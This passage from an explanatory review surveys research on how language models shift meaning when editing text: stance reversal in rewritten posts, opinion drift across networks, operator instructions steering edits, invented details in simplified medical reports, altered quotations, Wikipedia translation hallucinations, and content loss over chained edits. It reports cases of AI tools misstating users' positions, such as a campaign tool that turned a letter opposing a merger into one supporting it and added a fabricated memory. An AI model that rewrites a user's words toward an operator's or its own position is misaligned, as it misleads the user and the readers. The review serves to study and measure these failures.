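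Errors by the stance scorer are the hardest explanation to rule out. The scorer misclassified 18% of the human-written posts on feminism. The researchers started with posts it had classified correctly, so some rewrites would appear to change sides only because the scorer got them wrong. But random errors would affect both sides, so they can't explain why 61% of Gemma's rewrites changed sides in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

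A systematic error in the scorer could make rewrites appear to shift the author's position. The scorer learned to recognize opposition from real tweets, many of them hostile, so it may score a polite objection to feminism as support. Small changes in tone can also change its scores substantially. In one post, a Hillary Clinton supporter asked her to stop emailing and promised to vote for her. Qwen3 32B kept both the request and the promise but made the post more cheerful, and the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984.

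Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that human raters would help correct the scorer's mistakes. The examples show that models do reverse some authors' positions, but the percentages in the table are rough estimates until people label a large sample of the rewrites. Much of the pattern probably comes from politeness and sarcasm, and some from the models' own leanings.

### Writing from a stance instead of a draft

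Another experiment, in *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), found that models often fail to convey an assigned position, but it is less relevant to editing because the models write new arguments. A model receives a proposition such as "We should increase fuel tax" and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". It writes an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. In a separate session, the same model reads the argument and classifies it as one of the five stances.

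The researchers ran this test 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions, with nine models. The stance preservation rate is the average probability that the chosen stance matches the original. Random guessing would give 20%.

| Outcome | Meaning | GPT-5.4 | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | The two stances match | 59.3% | 43.8–68.6% |
| Polarisation | "Agree" becomes "agree strongly", or "disagree" becomes "disagree strongly" | 32.8% | 12.2–32.8% |
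| Flipping | The stance moves to the opposite side | 1.8% | 0.5–18.0% |
| Deviation from neutrality | "Neutral" becomes a position for or against | 5.9% | 1.6–13.7% |
| Moderation | A strong stance becomes a moderate one on the same side | 0.2% | 0.2–8.7% |
| Moderation to neutral | A position for or against becomes "neutral" | 0.0% | 0.0–8.2% |

Polarisation was the most common error for seven of the nine models. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors were on moderate stances. It preserved "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but "agree" only 14.7%. Prompting it to check its work as an impartial reviewer and allowing it more reasoning together raised its overall preservation rate to 77.5%.

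To find out whether GPT-5.4 was making errors in writing arguments or in reading them, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of its arguments about whether society should abandon AI. For each of the 20 arguments that were supposed to "agree", most readers judged that GPT-5.4 had failed to write the assigned stance. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." When the assigned stance was "disagree", most readers recognised it correctly in all 20 arguments, but GPT-5.4 read every one as "disagree strongly", so the polarisation on this proposition came entirely from how it read the arguments.

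This experiment is weak evidence about what happens to a person's own draft, because the model receives only a one-letter code for a stance and has to invent all the reasons, whereas an editor has the author's words to follow. The five-point scale is also a problem, since people can easily disagree about where "agree" ends and "agree strongly" begins. The results are more relevant when someone tells a chat model to "write a post saying I'm mildly against this" and readers then ask another model to summarise the post.

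### How small shifts could add up

A slight shift in one post hardly matters, but Tsirtsis and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if many people on a social network used the same editor. They adapted a model of opinion formation that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has a starting opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, people mix their starting opinion with the opinions they read:

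> new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions read

The average gives more weight to people with more influence on the reader. The number λ is stubbornness: at 1, a person would ignore everyone else. In the original model, people read what others really think. In the new version, they read what the editor has made of it:

> edited opinion = m × author's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

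Here ν is the one position the editor doesn't change, and m is the share of the author's opinion that remains after editing. The editor moves each post part of the way towards ν, so posts further from ν move more.

Suppose that people's starting opinions of a new tax average 0.40, which is slightly against it. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, and the editor keeps 90% of each opinion and pulls towards 0.8. It raises the average post from 0.40 to 0.44, a bias of 0.04. After people read these posts, their average opinion is:

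> 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.432

In the next round people write posts that already lean further towards the tax, and the editor pushes them again, to about 0.469. The average opinion rises to 0.455, then 0.472, and eventually settles at about 0.514. The population has gone from slightly against the tax to slightly in favour, and the total shift of 0.114 is nearly three times the bias in a single round of posts. (If the editor added a fixed 0.04 each time, the average would reach 0.56. Here the pull weakens as opinions get closer to 0.8.)

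The general result is:

> long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9. When people are more stubborn, the network dampens the bias instead. At a stubbornness of 0.6, the multiplier falls to about 0.63.

The formula holds only if everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, every post goes through the editor, and the editor's pull follows the straight-line rule above. The underlying model also assumes that people take edited posts at face value and never change their starting opinions.

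The researchers relaxed several of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users. They gave the users invented opinions on abortion and varying levels of stubbornness. In the simulations, 60% of users used an editor whose behaviour was based on Gemma's measured shifts. The long-run change in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. If the stance scorer exaggerated Gemma's shifts, the simulated changes in opinion are also too large.

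Nobody has measured the effect on a real platform. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, but it withdrew the tool in 2026.

### When the operator chooses the side

The models discussed so far had no instruction to favour either side. But most people use a model through a website or app, and the organisation that runs it, the operator, can give the model instructions that users never see.

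Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by adding a political viewpoint to the ones they gave Gemma. They compared six versions, from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", with instructions that gave no viewpoint. As the instructions became more liberal, the edits became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump. As they became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

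The biases reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* are easy to steer but may be harder to remove, although the abstract of a workshop version calls them "easily controllable". The models already had instructions to keep the user's meaning when the biases appeared. Röttger and colleagues also tested a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position. Writers seemed 6.2 points more extreme with it and 7.4 points more extreme without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

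An operator can also create a bias without mentioning a side. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the model Grok to add context to a post without editing it. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature and tried it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed X's four guidelines one at a time and traced the imbalance to the one that called for "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary".

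A case from California suggests how far an operator might go. In July 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 11 other attorneys general sued to stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros. Discovery (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger*, 2026). The group Neighbors for Strong Communities then texted Californians a warning that Paramount might leave the state, and the group's website offered to help them write to Bonta.

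Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposed the merger, tried the site on 20 August. Antell (2026) recounts in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* that she typed "Thank you AG Bonta for working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs." The site produced an email in her name that urged Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger. The email also included a memory of struggling to find work, which she had never described.

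The models in the experiments also reversed the position of some posts, but their general habits probably don't explain this letter. The letter reached the conclusion the campaign wanted, and its invented memory matched the site's suggestion that visitors describe a time when they had lost a job or struggled for money. The operator probably told the model what to argue or fixed the ending in advance, but this is an inference, because Antell didn't see the instructions. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* also reports the incident but relies on her account.

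The letters came from software by Influent, whose founder, Tanner Kelly, also co-founded the campaign group. Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the software helps people tell their real stories. Kelly told The Intercept (2026) that the campaign operates independently of Paramount, but declined to name its donors.

The site let people review the letter before sending it, and Antell caught the change because it contradicted her outright. Smaller shifts are easier to miss or accept. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their opinions, the writers left 77% of the paragraphs unchanged.

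## What do models add that the source did not say?

The letter that a campaign website produced in Rachel Antell's name contained a memory she had never described. The site's operator may have wanted that addition, but models also add statements when nobody has asked for any, and sometimes when they have been told not to.

Most of the research concerns simplification, where a good rewrite may have to add something, such as a definition of relapse. Some researchers count such definitions as errors and others count them as benefits, so their error rates aren't comparable. One set of medical summaries separates true additions from false ones, and more of its summaries contain true additions than false ones. Radiologists who checked simplified reports against the originals found little or no invented material, though they found other faults.

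### Additions by people and by older models

Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Ashwin Devaraj and colleagues compared sentences with their simplified versions in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, looking for insertions, deletions and substitutions. Raters graded each kind of change separately, giving 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a change that kept the main idea, and 2 for a change that lost it. Turning "I went on a trip last week" into "I went on a trip to Alaska last week" counts as an insertion, even if the writer did go to Alaska.

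The researchers applied the scheme to two collections of sentences that people had simplified. Wikilarge matches sentences from Wikipedia with sentences from its Simple English edition. Newsela matches news stories with versions that professional editors wrote for several reading levels. The researchers used only the simplest versions. Three crowd workers rated each pair, and the majority rating became the grade. Crowd workers also rated the output of five models. The table leaves out two older ones that often produced gibberish.

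| Simplified by | Collection | Insertion keeps the main idea | Insertion loses the main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Wikilarge | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| T5 | Wikilarge | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Access | Wikilarge | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| ControlTS | Wikilarge | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| People | Newsela | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| T5 | Newsela | 9.6% | 7.0% |

Professional editors added information to nearly a third of the news sentences, about twice as often as T5 did. Many of these additions probably came from elsewhere in the article, since the editors rewrote whole articles and may have moved a detail from one sentence to the next. Others are harder to defend, such as adding "experts said" to a statement when the original mentioned no expert. Comparing texts one sentence at a time can't distinguish these two kinds of addition.

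The models' additions could be serious. One medical source reported no difference in operating time or complication rates. In the model's version, there was not enough evidence to determine whether there was an important difference "when compared to conventional surgery". The model added a comparison that the source sentence didn't mention and turned a finding of no difference into a lack of evidence.

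Devaraj and colleagues also checked whether similarity scores reveal such changes. BERTScore fell fairly reliably as deletions got worse (a correlation of −0.75), but less reliably as insertions did (−0.40). A researcher who relies on these scores will therefore notice missing material more easily than added material.

### Is an explanation an error?

Researchers add a great deal when they summarize their own reviews for the public. For *PlainQAFact*, annotators with degrees in biomedical sciences examined 200 plain-language summaries of medical reviews, each written by the same people as the review's abstract. Of the 2,740 sentences, 44% explained something instead of simplifying a statement in the abstract. Two thirds of those explanations, or about 29% of all sentences, had no support in the abstract.

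The annotators agreed only moderately on which sentences were explanations (a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). More than 500 of the 1,213 explanations described methods or results rather than background knowledge, so the authors were probably drawing on the full review, which a model working from the abstract would not have.

Since a ban on additions would rule out good writing, recent error schemes look at whether an addition is true. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* treats the rewrite as a set of facts and defines one kind of error like this:

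> factuality hallucinations = (facts in the rewrite that are on topic and false) minus (facts that contradict the source)

Facts that contradict the source form a separate class, faithfulness hallucinations. Off-topic facts count as topic errors, whether or not they are true. A true, on-topic fact falls into none of these classes, even if the source never mentions it.

*PERCS* (2025), a collection of plain-language summaries for different kinds of reader, has guidelines for medical experts that include a category called "new information errors". It covers wrong definitions, synonyms that change the medical meaning, and inaccurate or misleading background, but not correct definitions.

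Suppose a model adds three statements to the earlier sentence about a drug that may reduce relapse: a correct definition of relapse, the true fact that the drug is a daily tablet, and the false claim that pharmacies sell it without a prescription. The schemes would treat them as follows. (FareBio is another collection of medical summaries, which the researchers behind *PlainQAFact* used to test their method.)

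| Scheme | Correct definition | True outside fact | False outside fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* | Insertion | Insertion | Insertion |
| FareBio, as described in *PlainQAFact* | "Factual hallucination" | "Factual hallucination" | Non-factual |
| *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* | No error | No error if on topic | Factuality hallucination |
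| *PERCS* | No new-information error | No new-information error | New-information error |

FareBio's label is useful because it distinguishes faithfulness to the source from truth. The collection contains 175 plain-language summaries that seven language models wrote from 25 scientific articles. Based on how the researchers regrouped the sentences, 53 of the summaries (30%) contained a correct explanation that the article did not support, and 33 (19%) contained at least one non-factual sentence. A summary could contain both. The models were condensing whole articles, which gave them more freedom than rewording a paragraph would.

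### Simplified reports for patients

Early neural systems for simplifying medical text wrote fluently but often got facts wrong. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), which reports on a competition between systems for this task, found that the most fluent ones generally also received high ratings for factual accuracy. The paper attributes this to the original abstract, which guides the model, but warns that even rare errors can do harm because people act on health information.

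Researchers often test models on radiology reports because patients increasingly see these reports before they see a doctor. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review, found 38 studies up to November 2025 that had produced 12,922 simplified reports, nearly all with OpenAI's GPT models. Of the 508 people who evaluated the reports, 387 were lay people, who can judge a report's clarity better than its accuracy.

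In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, four neuroradiologists each compared 30 reports with ChatGPT's summaries and found no fabricated findings. With only 30 reports, the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as one in ten. The radiologists thought the summary overemphasised a finding in 12% of their 120 responses, underemphasised one in 18%, and left out information in 5%. These faults are closer to the certainty shifts in X-ray sentences than to additions.

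In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, a second team tried 79 prompts and chose one that asks the model to act as a health literacy tool and "interpret" a finding at the level of a ten-year-old. Two radiologists found the output accurate 85% of the time, with little or no extraneous content. Most of the inaccuracies were presumably omissions or distortions rather than additions.

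Other studies report figures that cover more than additions. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, radiologists and general practitioners judged 10.5% of the simplified reports potentially misleading. A report can mislead because the model added something, left something out or worded something badly.

Some raters even reward additions. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two people and two reasoning models graded 100 summaries on criteria that included "Beneficial Supplementary Information". The researchers acknowledge that this criterion did not rule out harmful information and that the experts often disagreed. A model that scores well on it has added information that still needs to be checked for accuracy.

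Research on legal text is less advanced. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) points out that no existing measure of meaning preservation was designed for legal meaning, and introduces a set of human judgements on simplified French insurance contracts to train such a measure. Helpful explanations that a model adds ought to be less acceptable here than in medicine. If a model simplifies "water damage" by adding "such as a burst pipe or a flood", a policyholder may believe that the contract covers floods.

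### Text from elsewhere in the prompt

A model's additions can come from other material in the prompt as well as from what it learned in training. For example, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits seemed to incorporate the expert's comments.

Personalised summaries raise the same concern. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews and then three that a model had tailored to questions they had asked a chatbot. They understood the tailored summaries better, but practice may have helped because everyone read the expert ones first. *ReLay* also tested five models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.2, on personalising summaries using a reader's profile or records of what that reader or similar readers had wanted to know about other abstracts. Personalisation could make the summaries more helpful but could also introduce hallucinations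 and reinforce a reader's biases. *ReLay* doesn't trace each hallucination to a particular part of the prompt.

A study of translation gives a more direct example. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked four models to correct draft translations from English into Korean, one segment (usually a sentence) at a time. In one version of the test, the model received only the English segment and its draft translation. In the other, it also received the full document in both languages. The prompt labeled the document "for context only", forbade copying from it, and included the rule "Do not add or invent information."

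One segment was the headline "A final push for female equality". Without the document, the model's edited translation meant roughly "The final challenge to achieving gender equality." With the document, the model wrote a short paragraph saying that the World Bank wanted to reach gender parity sooner and was preparing to announce a strategy for improving the rights and economic opportunities of girls and women by 2030. The model had taken this material from elsewhere in the document.

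The model did translate the headline before adding statements of its own, unlike a model that answers a question in the text instead of editing it. The added statements may be true, and the document supports them, so they would pass an entailment check against the whole document but fail one against the headline alone. In the finished translation, the reader would get the World Bank's plans twice.

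Kim and Kim inspected segments with a translation edit rate above 100, meaning more than 100 edits per 100 words of a comparison text. Almost all of these segments contained fluent but irrelevant phrases.

The more sophisticated quality score, COMET, did not reveal the problem. This trained model estimates the quality of a translation from its meaning as well as its wording. It scored these faulty translations at around 0.78, while the unedited machine translations averaged 0.84 against a human reference. A researcher who looked only at COMET would see a slightly weak translation and miss that a headline had become a news story.

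The risk depended heavily on the model. This table shows how much each model changed the draft translation, measured by the same edit rate:

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.5 | 96.4 |

Llama 3 8B was at a disadvantage because its developer doesn't officially support Korean and the model can process only about 8,000 tokens at once. With the document included, the average prompt for GPT-4o mini was nearly twice that long. The paper doesn't name the model that rewrote the headline.

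Three professional translators ranked GPT-4o mini's edits about as highly as those of human post-editors, whether or not the model had the document, so borrowed passages can't have been common in its output. All four models are now old, and the experiment covers only one pair of languages. But the same borrowing could happen whenever someone pastes in a whole report and asks for one paragraph to be reworded.

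### Altered quotations

Documented cases show that unsupported additions reach publication. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counts the edits that went well. Quotations and citations are also overrepresented among these cases because outsiders can check them. Readers have much less reason to ask where a sentence of plausible background came from when a model adds one to an article.

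Many of the AI scandals in journalism involve articles that a model wrote from scratch rather than edited. Two cases in a list kept by the trade publication Press Gazette come closer to editing. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) recounts one in which *The New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, in words he had not used. A summary may be accurate and still be false as a quotation, because readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's exact words. It is unclear whether the tool was working from a particular speech or text, so this may not be a case of rewriting.

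Tobitt reports that the Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had breached its AI policy by using ChatGPT while editing them. The case therefore doesn't show that the edits changed what the articles said.

The best-known case is Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. In May 2026, five days after the book came out, Benjamin Mullin, a reporter at *The New York Times*, asked for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later the newspaper reported that the book contained quotations made up by AI, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher. In all, 26 quotations did not hold up, according to *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

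Rosenbaum used AI to "organize research, summarize documents, and refine language", and believes that it "fixed" some quotations during editing. That would be serious meaning drift, because a model editing a chapter's prose should not change what someone else said. The mistake is easy to make because a model rewriting a page treats quotations like the rest of the text unless it identifies them as words that must stay the same.

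But editing may not explain all, or even most, of the 26. Rosenbaum also recalls searches that returned quotations without a source. If a model invented a quotation during research, there was no original for editing to change. Comparing the published quotations with interview recordings and early drafts could show which were changed and when. No one caught all the errors, though the book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says editors caught the errors that looked wrong but missed some that read smoothly.

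### Translations on Wikipedia

A translation should contain only what the original article says, so additions are easier to identify than in a book with a complicated history. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit organisation, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that other Wikipedia editors noticed errors in the translations.

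The translators pasted articles into chat models. They also had instructions, in a public spreadsheet, to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and to use the suggestions only if they make it more readable and "don't change the meaning of the lead". An earlier version of the instructions recommended Grok.

Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list to avoid picking only bad ones. Lebleu found swapped sources and unsourced sentences, with no explanation. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs based on material unrelated to the subject. A handful of translations is too few to estimate an error rate.

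In one of the examples, a translated draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, cited a particular page of a book for the family's origins. Lebleu looked up the page and found that it didn't mention the family. The model may have copied the citation from the French article rather than added it, but 404 Media doesn't report whether the article contained it.

The working conditions may have made errors harder to catch. A job advertisement listed pay of $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that translators have no fixed quota and must check their work against the cited sources, but he acknowledged that "errors absolutely do occur". Translators who had produced unusually many articles for the hours they worked were responsible for some of the problem cases. The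 association has since added a check by a second language model, alongside human review.

Wikipedia's editors decided that a translator who receives four warnings within six months about content that fails verification will be blocked after one more example, but they did not ban the project.

### Wikipedia's rule on rewriting

On 20 March 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and the great majority supported the rule. The previous guideline had prohibited only new articles generated from scratch, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

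The rule makes an exception that lets editors ask for suggestions on their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that "LLMs can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning", so that the sources cited no longer support the text. Within a week, editors had narrowed the exception from "refinements" to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

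The warning is based on editors' experience rather than measurement, but it identifies a danger particular to texts with references. Suppose an article states that a mill closed in 1931, with a footnote to a local history. A model asked to improve the sentence writes that the mill closed in 1931 "after years of falling demand". The footnote now appears to support a cause that the local historian may never have mentioned. The citation makes the addition more convincing than it would be in an ordinary essay.

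Editors may still use language models to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's guideline requires them to know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, to remove any hallucinations, and to check the sources in the original article. Checking the sources would have exposed the problem with the La Bourdonnaye citation, whether the model introduced the problem or translated it from the original.

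## What happens when a document is edited many times?

Researchers usually test a single rewrite, but a working document may go through a chat model dozens of times. Each edit starts from the model's previous version, so an unnoticed error becomes part of the source text for the next one.

When researchers at Microsoft chained 20 edits together, the three best models they tested lost about a quarter of the document's content on average. The tasks were much harder than a grammar check, and most of the loss came from a few large failures. By contrast, some chains of paraphrases settle into a stable wording after a few rounds, while others are still losing facts after 100.

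### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Laban and colleagues published their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. The name refers to delegated work, in which someone gives a model a task and doesn't check every change. The benchmark contains 310 work environments, about six for each of its 52 fields, including Python programming, music notation and fiction. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, editing tasks (usually five to ten), and distractors, which are documents on the same topic that the tasks don't require.

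The ledger in the earlier round-trip example belongs to Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits it by expense type in one session and merges the parts in date order in another.

Suppose the ledger records $45 for pizza on 3 March and $20 for web hosting on 4 March. The two entries go into different files and should come back next to each other, with the same dates and amounts. If the model writes $54 for the pizza while splitting the ledger, the second session has no information that would reveal the error.

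The merged ledger becomes the starting point for the next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. After each round trip, a program compares the current ledger with the original:

> RS@k = similarity(original document, document after k interactions)

The reconstruction score (RS) ranges from 0 to 100. An RS@20 of 100 means the ledger's content has survived all ten round trips. General-purpose similarity measures were poor substitutes for the researchers' own comparison programs.

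Some edits normally can't be reversed. If a model sorts the sections of a report, for example, the new version doesn't show their original order. For tasks like this, the researchers have the model record that order in an extra file.

The researchers had a model judge check whether the models had attempted 12,409 of the edits. It found that they had attempted all or part of the task in 94% of cases, and only part of it in 17%. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

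### How much of the document survives

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models from six developers. This table shows the average reconstruction scores for seven of them:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
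| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

By the end, the top three models had lost an average of 25 points, and all 19 models had lost an average of 50. The score after one round trip did not reliably predict the final score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started with almost the same score but finished nearly 16 points apart.

The researchers call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only field in which most of the models passed (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, passed in 11 of the 52 fields.

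Ordinary prose was harder for the models than code or repetitive records. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3 on science and engineering documents but 89.9 on everyday ones, such as recipes. A recipe can express the same step in many ways, so the model has more opportunities to change it than it does with a molecule file, which has a strict format and many similar lines.

### A few large failures

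The average loss of 25% built up unevenly. In many rounds, the models returned the document almost unchanged, but then the score would drop by 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip.

The researchers define a critical failure as a round trip in which the score falls by at least 10 points. These failures account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. By the end of the chain, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had included at least one critical failure, compared with 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Better models had fewer of these failures and had them later.

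Across all its runs, Gemini lost an average of 19.2 points to critical failures. Only 38% of the runs had one, so those runs must have lost an average of about 50 points to them. The other runs lost fewer than 5 points on average. A user would therefore be more likely to get a nearly intact document or a badly damaged one than one that had lost exactly a quarter of its content.

News coverage sometimes missed this distinction. IT Brew, a trade publication, reported that the top models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time", but 25% was the average amount of content lost. The share of runs with a serious failure was higher.

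#### Missing content and wrong content

Laban and colleagues also divided the loss into deletion and corruption. They counted elements such as ledger entries or ingredients before and after the edits, and calculated:

> coverage = elements returned ÷ elements in the original (at most 1)
>
> deletion = 1 − coverage
>
> corruption = coverage − reconstruction score (from 0 to 1)

If a ledger has 100 entries before editing and 90 after, and it scores 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.15.

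Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano, two of the weakest models. For the two Claude models it caused only 22% to 27%, so most of their loss came from errors in content that was still there. The difference between models was smaller in a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, with deletions making up 28% to 43% of failures.

Corruption is harder for a user to notice than deletion. A ledger that comes back with half its entries is visibly shorter, but if all the entries are there and some amounts have changed, the user has to compare it with the original to find the errors.

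### Longer documents, extra files and tools

Longer documents degraded more. For this test, the researchers cut five documents, including a calendar and a playlist, to six different lengths each. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on the versions with about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those with about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20.

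The distractors also lowered scores more as the chain went on. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. The final gain ranged from about 3 to 8 points across the four models compared. This matters to anyone who keeps a folder of related files in a model's context while editing one of them.

In the main experiment, the model had to write out the edited document in its answer. Tools might seem an obvious improvement, because a model that can run code can change one part of a file without retyping the rest. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a basic set of tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four did worse:

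| Model | RS@20 without tools | RS@20 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The models with tools even had an advantage, since they could leave the distractors unopened and mostly did. The researchers suggest that the tools made the models process more text, with two to five times as many input tokens. The models could also run code, but GPT-4.1 used code alone for only 10% of its edits, and GPT-5.4 for 45%. For the other edits, they mostly used the file-writing tool, which replaces the whole file, so they had to reproduce all the text that was meant to stay the same.

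The test therefore provides little evidence about tools designed for small edits, such as one that replaces only a selected passage.

### How far these results apply

The 25% figure doesn't predict what happens when someone asks a model to correct the same essay 20 times, because many of the tasks reorganise a whole document, and these were among the hardest. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, splitting and merging tended to lower the score slightly, while working on individual strings of text tended to raise it slightly. Tasks that combined several operations were harder still, with an average score of 82.6 for tasks with five operations, compared with 94.0 for those with one.

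Nobody reviewed the document between steps in the experiment, so a damaged ledger went straight into the next task. An accountant who received a ledger with half its entries missing would presumably go back to the previous version. Each request also started a new session, so the model never had a chance to respond to a complaint.

In May 2026, after the paper had attracted wide attention, Microsoft Research published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, not a measure of overall ability or of how useful the results are to a user. It gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, which is consistent with the original results, where the five best models finished with scores between 66.0 and 80.9. The average loss for Python was less than 1%.

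Microsoft Research also points out that the tool set-up was simple and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised software. That is plausible, but its clarification includes no measurements of such systems.

Current models probably do better than those in the table, if progress has continued at a similar rate. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished with a score of 14.7, and GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test, from March 2026, finished with 71.5.

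### The telephone game

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last version is often very different from the first. Researchers have run similar experiments with language models, in which each model in a chain rewrites the previous one's output. These experiments are closer to everyday paraphrasing than DELEGATE-52 is, but they used older models.

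Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, starting from 20 texts written by people. Depending on the task, the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Each model ran five chains for every text and task.

After each step, programs measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. For each of these properties, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

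> final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the same value, called an attractor:

> attractor = I ÷ (1 − s)
>
> strength = 1 − s

Suppose that I is 0.1 and s is 0.6 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. A text that starts at 0.75 would reach 0.55 after one chain of 50 steps and 0.43 after a second. With more chains, it would settle near the attractor, 0.25. A text that starts below 0.25 would rise towards it. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, which is 0.4 here. At a strength of 1, every text would reach the attractor in one chain.

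The attraction was stronger when the task gave the model more freedom, so it was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing a text. When the models rephrased, the spread of positive and negative texts stayed much as it was at the start, but toxicity quickly fell close to zero. That fits the finding that models tend to make political posts more polite, and a chain gives them many chances to do so.

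Perez and colleagues didn't measure whether the meaning of the texts changed. A paraphrase could have the same length and mood as the original even if every name and number in it were different.

#### Counting the facts that remain

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, measured factual accuracy directly. They took 150 short texts from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts) and had a model translate each text into another language and back into English 100 times. After each round trip, a model judge calculated the share of claims in the English text that the original supported. A text that only grew vaguer could therefore still score well.

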